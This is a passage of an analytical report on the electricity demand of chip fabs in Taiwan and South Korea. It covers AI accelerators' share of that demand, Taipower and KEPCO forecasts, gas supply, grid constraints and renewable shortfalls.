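Taiwan's total electricity use can stay flat as new fabs open only while other industries keep shrinking or the weather stays mild. Steel and petrochemical plants could recover if the tariff situation improves, and a hot summer would increase the use of air conditioning. Growth in fab demand would then add to the national total instead of replacing other demand.

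### How much of it is for AI

De Vries's count for Greenpeace attributes only 375.8 GWh of Taiwan's electricity use in 2024 to making AI accelerators that outsiders could identify. That was about 1.6% of TSMC's use in Taiwan and 0.13% of the national total. It equals a constant load of 43 MW, less than a big new data centre draws.

Using the central estimates for wafer electricity and yield instead of de Vries's estimates hardly changes the figure for an H100's processor. The count's omissions make a bigger difference. They include Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, the CPUs and network chips in AI servers, and packaging.

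AI's part has grown a lot since then, because companies are buying far more accelerators and each new generation contains more silicon. The 3 nm figures from SemiAnalysis and TrendForce, an AI share of just under 60% and output of 180,000 wafers a month, give a rough idea of the scale. At the central 2,800 kWh per wafer, and assuming all the work is in Taiwan, a year at that rate would take:

0.6 × 180,000 × 12 × 2,800 kWh ≈ 3.6 TWh

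This is nearly ten times the 2024 count. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer figure covers all AI products and assumes a production rate that TSMC would reach only towards the end of 2026. It also excludes AI chips made on the older 5 nm family of processes, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell. Even so, the electricity used to make AI chips in Taiwan has probably risen from well under 1 TWh to several TWh, or from about 1% of the chip industry's use to around 7%.

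Most of the industry's electricity therefore still goes into making other products, such as phone and computer processors, memory and older kinds of chip. AI has a larger effect on the growth in electricity use, because it is the reason TSMC is expanding so fast.

### Earlier forecasts for TSMC

In August 2022, the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy cited a Bloomberg report that TSMC's share of Taiwan's electricity would rise from 6% in 2020 to 12.5% in 2025. The actual share in 2025 was about 9%. Reaching 12.5% would have taken nearly 36 TWh, 10 TWh more than TSMC used in Taiwan.

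The forecast was reasonable when Bloomberg published it. Doubling TSMC's share in five years required its electricity use to grow by about 16% a year even if Taiwan's total stayed flat, and the company's worldwide use grew by 17% in 2022. Then demand for chips slumped, and growth slowed to between 10% and 13% a year. The explanation given with the forecast was weaker. It emphasized EUV scanners, which each draw about a megawatt. TSMC had more than 80 of them, but running 80 all year would use only 0.7 TWh, about 4% of the company's 2021 electricity use, so the scanners alone could not have doubled its share. Doubling it would have required many more complete fabs, with all their other tools, pumps and cooling.

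S&P Global forecast that TSMC's share of Taiwan's electricity use would rise from 8% to almost 24% by 2030, according to a Data Center Dynamics article published after TSMC's 2023 figures were out. The article gives TSMC's electricity use in gigawatts, but the unit should apparently be hundreds of gigawatt-hours. If so, its "250 GW" for 2023 means 25 TWh, which is close to TSMC's total energy use that year, including natural gas. Its forecasts for 2030 would then be 79.4 TWh and 41.8 TWh.

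The higher forecast assumes that TSMC will ship 90% more wafers than in 2023, and the lower one assumes 50% more. The higher forecast therefore has 27% more wafers than the lower one, but 90% more electricity use, so wafer numbers explain only part of the difference. Dividing electricity by wafers suggests that electricity use per wafer rises by about two-thirds from 2023 in the higher forecast and by about a tenth in the lower one.

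An increase of two-thirds looks unlikely. The article links the 2023 jump in TSMC's electricity use per mask layer to 3 nm production, but most of that jump came from underused fabs, and it has since partly reversed. Electricity use per wafer can still rise because newer nodes need more layers, but the increase would be measured from 2023, when production was already inefficient.

Growth in TSMC's electricity use since the forecast also favours the lower case of 41.8 TWh in 2030. To reach 79.4 TWh, TSMC's worldwide use would have to grow by 22% a year from 2025, almost double its average of 12% over the previous four years. The lower case requires growth of about 8% a year. If the 12% average continued, TSMC would use about 51 TWh in 2030, some of it abroad. The 24% share appears to repeat the error of counting overseas fabs as Taiwanese demand, since it matches TSMC's entire 79.4 TWh divided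 by a national total of about 330 TWh.

### Taipower's forecast to 2035

Taipower also forecasts about 80 TWh for 2030, or 24% of the national total, but for the whole chip industry rather than TSMC alone. TSMC uses a little over half of the industry's electricity, so the two forecasts for the company differ by almost a factor of two. If that proportion holds, Taipower's figure implies that TSMC will use about 44 TWh in 2030, or 13% of the national total. TSMC would then pass the 12.5% share that Bloomberg reported for 2025 in around 2029.

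*台電估今年半導體用電量520億度 2035年增至1100億度* (Taiwan's Central News Agency, 2026) gives Taipower's forecasts of the semiconductor industry's electricity use. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those forecasts and the accompanying shares.

| | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip industry (TWh) | 52 | 80 | 110 |
| Share of Taiwan's electricity | 17.7% | 24.3% | 30.4% |
| Implied national total (TWh) | 294 | 329 | 362 |
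| Everything else (TWh) | 242 | 249 | 252 |

The implied national total grows by 2.4% a year, close to the 2.5% in the economy ministry's forecast of June 2026. Chips account for about 85% of the increase. Demand from everything else rises by only 10 TWh in nine years, and data centres could take all of that. According to TrendForce, the ministry has counted applications for 1.1 to 1.2 GW of data centres through 2035, which would use about 10 TWh a year if run around the clock. Homes, shops and all other factories would then have to use no more in 2035 than they do now.

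That may be too low, particularly as the ministry also expects hotter weather to raise demand. But a higher rate would make little difference to the chip industry's share. If all other electricity use grew by 1% a year, the industry would still use 29% of Taiwan's electricity in 2035. The forecast depends almost entirely on whether the industry's own use reaches 110 TWh.

Reaching 80 TWh by 2030 requires growth of 11% a year, a little faster than the 9% at the start of 2026. At 9%, the industry would use 73 TWh in 2030. Taipower expects growth to slow to less than 7% a year after 2030.

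Construction already under way makes the 2030 figure plausible. TSMC has 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants running in Taiwan and another 13 being built, according to 香港中通社. If each new plant used as much electricity as the average existing one, the total for these sites would rise by about two-thirds. This estimate is rough because a packaging plant uses far less than a fab, and some of the new buildings may not be full by 2030. A slump in chip sales like the one in 2023 would not greatly reduce electricity use at plants already running. It would be more likely to delay new plants, which would make the 2035 figure more likely than the 2030 one to be too high.

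Taipower also gives forecasts in gigawatts. *半導體2030年電力需求達1070萬瓩 台電公布未來十年布局* (鍾, 2026) reports that Taipower expects the industry to need 10.7 GW in 2030 and 14.6 GW in 2035. Using 80 TWh evenly over a year takes only 9.1 GW, and 110 TWh takes 12.6 GW. Both are about 85% of Taipower's figures, so the forecasts in gigawatts are probably for peak demand or the capacity that companies book, which is normally higher than their average use.

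In a separate statement, Taipower estimates that chips and AI together will add more than 5 GW by 2030. In the forecast above, the industry's average load rises by 3.2 GW between 2026 and 2030. The larger figure may include data centres, refer to peak capacity or start from an earlier year.

The government has repeatedly revised its forecasts of national electricity demand, first down and then up. In July 2024 it expected demand to grow by 2.8% a year to 2033 (Taipei Times, 2024). It later cut the rate to 1.7% for the decade to 2034, then raised it to 2.5% in June 2026. By August, Premier Cho Jung-tai was promising to raise the forecast again because of AI and chips (Taipei Times, 2026). Demand grew by an average of 1.2% a year over the past decade. The forecasts have been wrong mainly about the rest of the economy, where demand fell in 2025 as heavy industry cut production. They have been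 much closer for chipmakers, whose use has grown by around 10% a year.

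## Whether Taiwan's power system can keep up

Taiwan had enough electricity for its fabs in 2025 and will probably have enough until about 2030, as long as new gas-fired plants open on time. Fabs could still run short of power if gas tankers fail to arrive or if the lines and substations near a science park are already full. Chip buyers may also insist on clean electricity, which Taiwan has too little of.

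### Generating capacity

Taiwan's economy ministry calls a day green when the reserve margin, the spare generating capacity as a percentage of demand, is above 10%. *Taiwan says 2025 power supply stayed ample as demand eased* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry counted 342 green days in 2025 and that the margin stayed above 6% all year.

The margin was tighter on the other 23 days. Peak demand is around 40 GW, so a 6% margin is about 2.4 GW, less than the 2.9 GW that TSMC's Taiwanese sites draw on average. Mild weather and weak heavy industry also made it an easy year for the grid. Taipower expects the chip industry's average load to grow by 3.2 GW between 2026 and 2030. A 6% margin would not cover that growth, so the fabs now under construction depend on new power plants.

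Solar panels give Taiwan ample power at midday, but TrendForce notes that the strain on the grid is shifting to the evening peak, when the panels stop generating and Taipower has to balance gas, hydropower and storage. Fabs draw almost as much power at 7 p.m. as at noon, so solar panels alone cannot supply a new fab.

The ministry is relying mainly on gas. It plans for Taipower and private companies to add about 26 GW of gas-fired units between 2026 and 2035, many of them at existing power stations such as Taichung, Hsinta and Talin. That figure doesn't subtract the capacity of old plants that will close.

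A rough calculation shows how many closures the plan could absorb. In Taipower's forecast, the chip industry uses 58 TWh more in 2035 than in 2026, or 6.6 GW around the clock. All other users add 10 TWh, or perhaps 1.5 GW at the peak. With the government's planning target of 15% in reserve, the new demand needs:

(6.6 GW + 1.5 GW) × 1.15 ≈ 9.3 GW

That leaves nearly 17 GW of new gas units to replace old plants. If a third of the units were late, only about 8 GW would be left.

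A fight over coal could use up that much. On 10 November 2026, lawmakers from the two main opposition parties proposed changes to the air pollution law that would force 15 coal-fired units, with 9.72 GW between them, to retire early. Newtalk新聞's *藍白提空污法修法 經部：影響580億度發電、備用容量率轉負* (2026) carried the ministry's response. The ministry said the units generate about 58 TWh a year, more than all of Taiwan's homes used in 2025, and that without them the planning reserve would turn negative in 2028 and 2029. (The planning reserve compares capacity with the highest demand forecast for the year, not with demand on a given day.)

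The ministry was arguing against the bill, but its claim is plausible. If peak demand reaches 43 GW by then, 9.72 GW would be 23% of it, well over the 15% target. The bill would also restrict the use of retired coal units as emergency backup. If a local government took more than four months to review a plant's permit renewal, the plant would have to stop at once.

Taiwan has had no nuclear power since May 2025, when the licence of the last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, expired. The legislature had just changed the law to allow extensions of up to 20 years. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of voters supported restarting Maanshan if it proved safe, but the referendum failed because the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. In November 2025 the ministry accepted Taipower's assessment that Maanshan and another closed plant, Kuosheng, could run again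 after safety inspections. Maanshan's two reactors have a capacity of about 1.9 GW, more than half of the demand the chip industry is due to add by 2030.

Tung Tzu-hsien, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Pegatron, wants to go much further and build ten nuclear units in ten years. Ten 1 GW units running 90% of the time would generate about 79 TWh a year, more than the chip industry's forecast increase to 2035, but the problem is the schedule.

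### Fabs go up faster than power plants

A chipmaker can usually build or expand a fab in two to three years, and sometimes faster by converting an existing building. Large power plants often take more than ten years, according to TrendForce, because developers have to acquire land, pass an environmental assessment and negotiate with local residents before lengthy construction. If a company decides in 2027 to build a fab, it could need power by 2030, but a power station proposed the same year might not open until 2037.

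Taipower therefore has to build plants for fabs that nobody has announced yet, and official forecasts of demand keep changing. Starting from 286 TWh in 2025, the June 2026 revision from 1.7% to 2.5% growth a year adds this much after ten years:

286 × (1.025¹⁰ − 1.017¹⁰) ≈ 28 TWh

This is a constant load of about 3.1 GW, more than TSMC now draws in Taiwan. A single revision added all of it, with no more lead time than a large plant typically needs.

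The gap is smaller in practice than these dates suggest. Many of the planned gas units will go on sites where land and grid connections are already available, which removes some of the slowest steps. A new fab also takes a year or two to fill with machines and wafers, so it reaches full load well after the building is finished. But Taipower still has less time to correct a forecast that is too low than one that is too high, because delaying a power station is easier than speeding one up.

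### Imported gas

Gas generates close to half of Taiwan's electricity, and nearly all of it arrives by sea as liquefied natural gas (LNG). LNG has to be kept cold in large insulated tanks, so stocks are small. Taiwan requires 11 days' supply, rising to 14 days in 2027. Coal can sit in a pile for weeks, but its share of Taiwan's electricity fell from 45.9% in 2016 to 35.3% in 2025. The decline made the air cleaner but left Taiwan more dependent on regular gas deliveries.

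More fabs will mean more tankers. Suppose that gas supplies all of the chip industry's extra 58 TWh in 2035, from plants that turn 55% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A tonne of LNG contains about 13.9 MWh, so the extra fuel is:

58 TWh ÷ 0.55 ÷ 13.9 MWh per tonne ≈ 7.6 million tonnes a year

Taiwan now imports a little over 20 million tonnes, so this would raise the total by about a third. It would take around 100 more cargoes a year, or two a week. Without more tanks, storage would fall from 11 days to about 8. The coal units in the opposition's bill also generate 58 TWh, so replacing them with gas would take another 7.6 million tonnes. Any renewable or nuclear electricity would reduce these amounts.

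The war between the United States and Iran tested this dependence in 2026 by disrupting gas supplies from the Persian Gulf. Qatar, whose tankers leave through the Strait of Hormuz, had been providing about a third of Taiwan's LNG. The available electricity data show no sign of industrial rationing, since industry used slightly more electricity in June than a year earlier.

Higher fuel costs were slow to reach customers. In March 2026 the government's tariff committee kept the average electricity price at NT$3.7823 per kWh, and in July the rating agency Fitch said that Taiwan's energy prices did not yet fully reflect high energy costs. Taipower absorbs the difference. Its accumulated losses stood at NT$367.2 billion at the end of May, much of that from the surge in fuel prices in 2022 and 2023, and its liabilities were about NT$2.78 trillion. Taipower also has to borrow to build new plants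 and lines, so a long period of expensive gas could slow construction even if gas deliveries were not interrupted.

A disruption that stopped most gas deliveries, such as a blockade of Taiwan, would be far more serious than one that made suppliers send cargoes from elsewhere. Taiwan's tanks hold less than two weeks' supply, so the government would have to cut gas consumption quickly, and power plants are the main users. This is the strongest argument for nuclear plants, because a reactor can run for about 18 months between refuellings.

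### Lines and substations

Power stations feed 345-kilovolt trunk lines, substations lower the voltage to 161 kilovolts, and more lines carry the power to a science park with its own substations. Every line and transformer overheats if it carries too much power. Taipower also has to plan for equipment failures. If two 500 MW transformers supply an area, it can safely promise only about 500 MW, because either one may have to carry the whole load. Once demand reaches that limit, a fab that needs 100 MW more has to wait for a third transformer, even if power stations elsewhere have spare capacity.

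Northern Taiwan's power supply is already constrained. In 2024 Taipower stopped approving data centres larger than 5 MW in Taoyuan and the areas north of it. According to the ministry's statement on the coal bill, if the Hoping coal plant on the east coast closed early, Taipei, Keelung, Yilan and part of New Taipei would generate 4.7 GW less than they need, and the grid can send them at most 4.2 GW from the north-west. They would be 0.5 GW short even if the rest of Taiwan had power to spare.

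Taichung, where TSMC has some of its fabs, is also at risk. The ministry warned that new factories in the city's science park might have trouble getting power if the coal units at the local power station had to close by the end of 2028, before the station's second group of gas units was ready.

Such local shortages may not show up in national figures. TrendForce reports that the power system has room for another 2 to 3 GW of data centres, about twice what developers have applied for through 2035. But it warns that projects may be delayed or have to go elsewhere if a science park or city lacks substation capacity. Land purchases and talks with local communities can delay power lines and substations, as they do power plants.

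Chipmakers have some control over this limit because they choose where to build. TSMC put part of its N2 production in Kaohsiung, where the Hsinta and Talin power stations are. But it can't move an existing fab, and expanding next to one has advantages for staff and suppliers over building far away.

### Why a momentary dip can ruin wafers

Fabs need a steady voltage as well as enough energy. When lightning or an excavator damages a line, the voltage falls across the surrounding network until circuit breakers isolate the fault, often in about a tenth of a second. The dip makes lights flicker in a home, but in a fab it can open relays and shut down the motors of pumps and fans. If the plasma in an etching machine goes out halfway through a step, or the pressure rises in a deposition chamber, the wafer inside may have a flaw that no later step can repair.

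Wafers outside the machines can spoil too. Some steps have to follow each other within hours, before air damages the exposed surface, but restarting takes time because engineers must first clean and test the tools.

In December 2010, a voltage drop of 0.07 seconds stopped machines at Toshiba's flash-memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Toshiba warned that its shipments could fall by up to 20% in January and February. In March 2018, an outage of about half an hour at Samsung's plant in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, cost the company around 50 billion won (a little over US$45 million).

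The losses can be large because a fab contains months of unfinished work. A fab that starts 60,000 wafers a month and takes 17 weeks to process each one has about 235,000 in progress. Most would survive a dip, since only those in a machine or waiting for a time-sensitive step are at risk. But if a dip ruined 5,000 wafers that were halfway through, the fab would waste about 7 GWh of electricity, at the central estimate of 2,800 kWh per finished wafer. Replacing them would take four months.

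Toolmakers design equipment to withstand brief voltage drops. An industry standard called SEMI F47 requires it to keep running for a fifth of a second at half the normal voltage. Fabs add batteries or flywheels for delicate tools, and diesel generators for safety systems. Backing up an entire fab for hours would take a small power station, so a long blackout usually stops production.

Voltage dips come from faults in lines and switchyards, so a healthy reserve margin can't prevent them. In March 2022 a mistake at the Hsinta power station's switchyard disconnected about a third of Taiwan's generation and cut power to more than five million households. Preventing such failures takes better equipment and more alternative routes through the grid.

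### Clean electricity

TSMC plans to use 60% renewable electricity by 2030 and 100% by 2040. It already reports 100% at its overseas sites, but its fabs in Taiwan reached only 11.4% in 2025.

TSMC has signed contracts for 7.3 GW of renewable capacity, which should supply 15.9 TWh a year once every project is running. Chao, research director of the Taiwan Climate Action Network (a coalition of campaign groups), expects TSMC to use about 40 TWh in Taiwan in 2030 and compares the two figures in *TCAN Welcomes TSMC's More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway*. The table makes the same comparison with two other estimates of demand.

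| TSMC's use in Taiwan in 2030 | 60% of it (TWh) | Shortfall after contracts (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 38 TWh, if use grows by 8% a year | 22.8 | 6.9 |
| 40 TWh, Chao's estimate | 24.0 | 8.1 |
| 44 TWh, if TSMC keeps its share of Taipower's forecast | 26.4 | 10.5 |

The shortfall will be bigger if projects open late or if some of them supply TSMC's sites abroad. TSMC has published neither an opening schedule nor Taiwan's share of the contracts. The shortfall will be a little smaller if TSMC counts the target across the whole company. For example, if it uses 40 TWh in Taiwan and 6 TWh abroad, all of the latter renewable, 60% of the 46 TWh total is 27.6 TWh. The sites abroad cover 6 TWh of that, so Taiwan has to supply the other 21.6 TWh, which leaves a gap of 5.7 TWh.

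Filling an 8 TWh gap would take about 2 GW of offshore wind or 6.5 GW of solar panels at typical Taiwanese output. Large solar farms have become harder to build. 總統府's *環境影響評估法修正第五條條文* (2025), a November 2025 law, requires an environmental assessment for projects of at least 40 MW or 40 hectares. The thresholds are 10 MW or 5 hectares on slopes and water, and projects of any size need an assessment in important wetlands and on some farmland. According to the Taipei Times, the ministry responded that exporters such as TSMC need enough green energy to stay competitive and that existing rules already protected the environment.

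Solar panels on the fabs can't fill the gap. Chao points out that TSMC's Taiwanese fabs have only 8.45 MW of solar between them, less than the 14.6 MW above the car park at its Arizona site. But 8.45 MW generates about 10 GWh a year, or 0.04% of what those fabs use, so even a hundred times as many panels would supply only 4%.

In the Eco-Business essay *TSMC's renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan's AI chip advantage at risk*, published before TSMC disclosed the 11.4% figure, Chao argues that customers might turn the shortfall into a limit on output. AMD wants to cut its suppliers' carbon intensity by 25% between 2024 and 2030, and NVIDIA, Apple, Microsoft and Google are also paying more attention to emissions in their supply chains. According to an analysis cited in the essay, making a 2 nm chip at TSMC in Taiwan causes 47% more emissions than making its Intel counterpart in Oregon, largely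 because Oregon's electricity is cleaner. If customers made low carbon emissions a condition of purchase, TSMC could lose orders or have to charge less.

That is possible, but there is little sign of it in AI chips. Customers compete for TSMC's output, and its production grew in 2025 while its Taiwanese fabs got nearly nine-tenths of their electricity from other sources. Missing its 60% target would not stop TSMC's machines from running. Switching to Intel would mean redesigning a chip for a different process. AMD's target is for carbon intensity, which TSMC can lower by using less electricity per wafer.

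The shortfall in renewable power would limit chip supply if officials wrote minimum renewable shares into the permits for new fabs. Otherwise, it mainly threatens TSMC's reputation and adds to its costs. Chao wants TSMC to commit to such shares during the environmental assessments. *Taiwan can power its AI chip boom — but not with green energy* (Yu, 2026), written after a debate on chips and energy at an industry fair in Taipei, reaches the same conclusion about the shortfall.

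### What the 2026 energy law changed

On 21 August 2026, Taiwan's legislature passed the first major changes to its energy management law in nearly a decade. The rule that matters most for fabs requires large new users of electricity to install their own generators or storage. Lawmakers weakened this rule considerably before passing it.

| | July 2026 draft | Law passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Existing, new and expanding large users | New and expanding large users only |
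| What they install | Generation and storage | Generation or storage |
| Threshold | 5 MW of contracted power, as planned by the ministry | Left to the regulator |
| Transition period | About five years, as planned by the ministry | Left to the regulator |

The threshold and transition period in the draft column come from *立法委員陳亭妃籲《能源管理法》子法儘速明確 避免企業無所適從* (杜, 2026), which reports what the economy minister told a legislative committee in July. The minister expected the rule to affect more than 700 companies. Taiwan's main industry federation put the number at over 400 and asked lawmakers to apply the rule only to new or expanded plants (中央社, *立院審查能源管理法 工總盼適用範圍新設或擴建案*, 2026). Its reasons were that existing sites lack space and that most insurers refuse to cover storage because of safety concerns (三立新聞網, *屋頂光電新制急轉彎！ 工總呼籲用電大戶發電條例也轉一下*).

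The federation got most of what it wanted. Greenpeace and other groups criticised the exemption for existing users, which covers every fab now running unless its owner expands it. The ministry's summary of the generation requirement, in 鉅亨網's *AI吃電大戶皮繃緊了！能管法三讀通過 新設AIDC要自備電力或儲能* (2026), refers only to generating equipment for the company's own use, which could include gas turbines. The Taipei Times, however, described the required generation as renewable.

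In September the threshold, the amount of equipment and the deadline were all still undecided, a PwC Taiwan executive said in 蕃新聞's *《能源管理法》修正案三讀通過 企業能源管理邁入供電韌性新階段* (2026). The executive added that few factories have staff who have run large generators.

The penalties are too small to influence a chipmaker. A company that ignores a warning faces a fine of NT$150,000 to NT$750,000, and regulators can fine it repeatedly. At Taiwan's average price, a fab drawing 100 MW spends about NT$378,000 an hour on electricity, so the maximum fine equals about two hours of power. A chipmaker that needs the ministry's goodwill for its next project will probably comply anyway.

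How much the law helps depends on what companies install. Batteries can store cheap midday power for the evening and, if connected for the purpose, protect a fab from voltage dips. On-site gas turbines reduce the load on nearby lines but burn the same imported fuel as Taipower's. Solar panels help least. An older rule already requires users with at least 5 MW of contracted power to install renewable capacity equal to 10% of that amount, but at typical output, solar panels of that size supply only about 1.4% of the electricity used by a fab running at its contracted power.

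In October 2026, Taiwanese media reported that Taipower was considering making large electricity users help pay for power plants. *用電大戶需分攤電廠建設成本？* (莊, 2026) quotes Taipower's reply that this was only an early idea, with no concrete plan.

### Why officials and critics disagree

Officials can point out that the margin stayed above 6% throughout 2025, and that the gas programme is nearly three times as large as the forecast growth in demand requires. In August 2026 they promised to add still more supply (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan plans higher power growth to meet AI demand, officials say*). They can also keep old coal units in reserve if new plants are late, unless the opposition's bill passes. The fabs may also need less power than Taipower expects. If the chip industry's use keeps growing at the rate of early 2026, its average load in 2030 will be 0.8 GW below Taipower's forecast.

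Critics point to risks in that plan. The mild summer and weak heavy industry that helped in 2025 may not recur. Tung's call for ten reactors implies that the planned gas and renewables won't be enough for an economy built on electronics. Chao also wants less gas, but would replace it with renewables, arguing that a closed shipping route could otherwise force Taiwan to choose between its most important industry and its energy security. Both have a point about fuel, because new gas plants raise the reserve margin but don't add gas storage.

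On generating capacity alone, the officials have the better case until about 2030. Their plan has room for some delays, and they can decide when most old plants close. After that, whether Taiwan has enough capacity depends on projects that have barely started and on a dispute over coal that the ministry may lose. The critics are more persuasive about bad years than about average ones, because a reserve margin assumes that gas plants have fuel, and in a bad year they might not.

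Any one chipmaker is more likely to face a late substation than a national blackout. A late substation might delay one fab by months without affecting the others. A long interruption to gas deliveries is much less likely, but it could affect every fab in Taiwan within two weeks.

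## Power for chip plants in South Korea, Japan and the United States

Making an accelerator's memory uses more electricity than making its processor, and most of that memory comes from South Korea. The country's chipmakers use nearly as much power as Taiwan's, but South Korea's grid is more than twice the size. Their main difficulty is getting power to the new fabs near Seoul. Fabs in Japan and the United States use much less power, and too little production will move there by 2030 to reduce demand on Taiwan's grid by much.

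### What Samsung and SK hynix use now

Samsung's chip division used 30.4 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025, according to Samsung Electronics (2026). That was 5% more than in 2024 and slightly more than TSMC used.

Samsung's chip division used about 26 TWh of electricity in South Korea, an average of 3 GW, which is almost the same as TSMC's load in Taiwan. This is an estimate, because Samsung publishes its electricity use by division and by country but not for each division within each country. The chip division's main plants abroad are in China and the United States. The whole company used 4.9 TWh in China and the Americas, so the chip division must have used at least 25.5 TWh in South Korea. It cannot have used more than 26.6 TWh, Samsung's total for the country.

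South Korea generated 595.6 TWh in 2025, according to 박 (2026), *반도체·AI에 발전량 58% 더 필요"…전문가들 "전력대책 시급*, a report on a National Assembly debate. Samsung's chip plants used 4.4% of that, while TSMC used about 9% of Taiwan's electricity.

The best clue to SK hynix's electricity use is its bill. *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 한전 '전기료 25조 선납' 제안 거절* (권, 2026) reports that in 2026 the state-controlled utility KEPCO asked Samsung for roughly 20 trillion won and SK hynix for 5 trillion, about five years of bills in advance. If both pay the same price, SK hynix buys a quarter as much electricity as Samsung, or 6.7 TWh a year. But it also has gas plants of just under 0.6 GW each at Icheon and Cheongju. If they ran 60% of the time and SK hynix used all their output, its total would be about 13 TWh a year.

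Together, the two companies use 33 to 39 TWh, or about 6% of South Korea's electricity, and draw around 4 GW on average. Little of this was for AI accelerators in 2024. De Vries estimated for Greenpeace that making them used 608 GWh outside Taiwan that year. Even if all of it had been used in South Korea, it would have been about 0.1% of the country's generation.

### Yongin

Yongin, a city south of Seoul, is due to get two of the world's largest chip sites. SK hynix is building memory fabs on one, and Samsung plans six fabs on the other for memory and for other companies' processors. In 2023 officials expected the two sites to need more than 10 GW by 2050, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Declared RE100... The Power Supply Dilemma of Yongin Semiconductor Cluster*. The figure has since risen to 15 GW, with 9 GW for Samsung and 6 GW for SK hynix, and the government now expects demand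 to pass 14 GW by 2041.

KEPCO has signed supply agreements for 12 of the 15 GW and hopes to sign the last one, for 3 GW at Samsung's site, in 2027. But *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료* (황, 2026) points out that an agreement is not the same as delivery. The dates for lines and substations still depend on permits and on the fabs' own schedules.

| Year | SK hynix site (6 GW) | Samsung site (9 GW) |
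|---|---|---|
| 2026 | First supply line opens | Site preparation begins |
| 2029 | – | First fab due to open |
| 2031–2032 | More local lines and an east-coast route | Three 1 GW gas plants |
| 2035 | – | Upgrades to existing lines |
| Later | – | New lines from the east coast and central regions |

The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry, Jeonnam-Gwangju Integrated Metropolitan City, KEPCO, and Corporations Participate* describes most of these stages in its account of agreements signed in August 2026. SK hynix's first power line can carry 2.83 GW, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Power Duct Penetration for Power Supply to Yongin Wonsam Semiconductor Cluster*. A separate 1.05 GW gas plant is planned to supply heat and power to the same site.

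Samsung's three gas plants will replace old coal plants elsewhere, so they add little to the country's total capacity. They are useful because they stand next to the fabs and need only short power lines. The 2023 plan called for six such plants, then more than 7 GW delivered over long-distance lines from 2037, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Six LNG Power Plants in Yongin Semiconductor Complex*.

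So far the fab schedule has moved earlier. Samsung wants to start running its first Yongin fab in 2029, one to two years earlier than planned, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026). The last fabs on the two sites are now due 7 and 12 years earlier than planned, as The Asia Business Daily's *KEPCO to Supply 3GW to 'Honam Semiconductor' from 2029* reports.

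The 2029 opening date for the first fab looks optimistic regardless of the power supply. The state developer aims to have the land ready for Samsung to start building by 2028, which leaves about a year for construction that usually takes two or three. If the fab did open in 2029, it might have to run for up to three years before all the gas plants were ready, and would depend on nearby power lines until then.

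### How much of the 15 GW the fabs will really draw

South Korea's planners do not expect chipmakers to use all the power they contract for. In August 2026 the committee that prepares the national electricity plan counted 36.8 GW of contracts with chipmakers and other advanced industries as likely to go ahead. It expects these contracts to add only about 24.5 GW to peak demand in 2040, or two-thirds of the contracted amount. These figures come from The Asia Business Daily's *"Impact of Mega Projects" Maximum Power Demand Up 19.4%* (2026). At the same ratio, Yongin's 15 GW would add 10 GW to peak demand.

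In a much-quoted warning, Jeong Yong-hoon, a nuclear engineer at the Korean university KAIST, estimates that the new chip sites and AI data centres need 39.7 GW, or 348 TWh a year, equal to 58% of South Korea's 2025 generation. They would use 348 TWh only if they drew the full 39.7 GW for all 8,760 hours of the year, and actual use would probably be well below that.

The contracts are also large compared with what chipmakers will soon need. The government wants to double memory production within five years. Samsung and SK hynix now draw about 4 GW for everything they make in South Korea, so doubling all of it at today's efficiency would take another 4 GW. By 2032, SK hynix's first line, Samsung's three gas plants and the first stage of another cluster in the south-west should provide 8.8 GW of capacity. Two-thirds of that, 5.9 GW, would be more than the doubling requires.

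If those projects are finished on time, power should not hold back South Korean memory production before the early 2030s. The gas plants are the weakest part of the plan. Jeong says they are hard to add quickly because gas turbines are in short supply. Data-centre developers in the United States are also buying turbines, so demand for electricity to run AI chips may delay the gas plants needed to make memory for those chips.

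### Lines and the people who live near them

Running the Yongin fabs at full capacity later in the 2030s will require electricity from far away. Only about 1.9 GW is available locally, according to a National Assembly Research Service report described by Digital Today. KEPCO plans to build 1,153 km of 345-kilovolt lines by 2036 to bring power from the east coast and the south-west, but the research service doubts that KEPCO will finish on time.

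Power stations on South Korea's east coast already hold back some of their output because too few transmission lines run to Seoul. In 2024 the city of Hanam refused a permit for equipment at the end of a new line from the coast, and KEPCO, the national utility, had to appeal to overturn the decision.

At Yongin, residents object to new transmission towers and to the fabs' water supply. Ko (2026), in *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*, reports that 43% of landowners had accepted the state developer's terms and the rest had asked for a ruling on higher compensation. The developer says that 99% of the private land has been settled or has completed the compensation process. Both figures can be true, because the process can end in compulsory purchase.

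Some politicians would rather move the fabs. In early 2026 the governing Democratic Party's branch in North Jeolla, a south-western province, set up a committee to bring Samsung's Yongin project there.

Funding is also a problem, though mostly for KEPCO. It plans to invest 113 trillion won in its networks by 2038 (이, 2026, *호남 반도체 산단 6GW 전력공급 협약 연내 추진…용인 9GW는 내년*). In June 2026 it owed 210.7 trillion won and was paying about 11.5 billion won a day in interest, or 4.2 trillion won a year, which is about as much as Samsung's electricity bill. The request for advance payment was meant to help fund the grid, but both chipmakers refused because they could not be sure the chip boom would last five years.

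The chipmakers can still afford the lines they need. *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자* (권, 2026) reports that SK hynix approved about 54 trillion won for two new fabs in a single day in August. Samsung has started recruiting government energy officials for its in-house think tank, and *Samsung bolsters energy team as chip projects test power supply* (Wang, 2026) connects this recruiting to the power needs of the company's new sites.

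### Building where the power is

In June 2026 the South Korean government announced a second big chip cluster in Honam, the south-western region around Gwangju. Samsung and SK hynix would each build two memory fabs there, for about 800 trillion won in all. The site would need 6.3 GW.

In July, 김 (2026, *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?*) objected that the power and water plans for South Korea's southwestern chip complex gave little more than a general direction, and that this planning had taken at least two years at Yongin. KEPCO signed an agreement for the first 3 GW only six weeks after the complex was announced. This stage can move quickly because it needs only a branch from an existing line and one substation. The second 3 GW needs another line, whose route is undecided.

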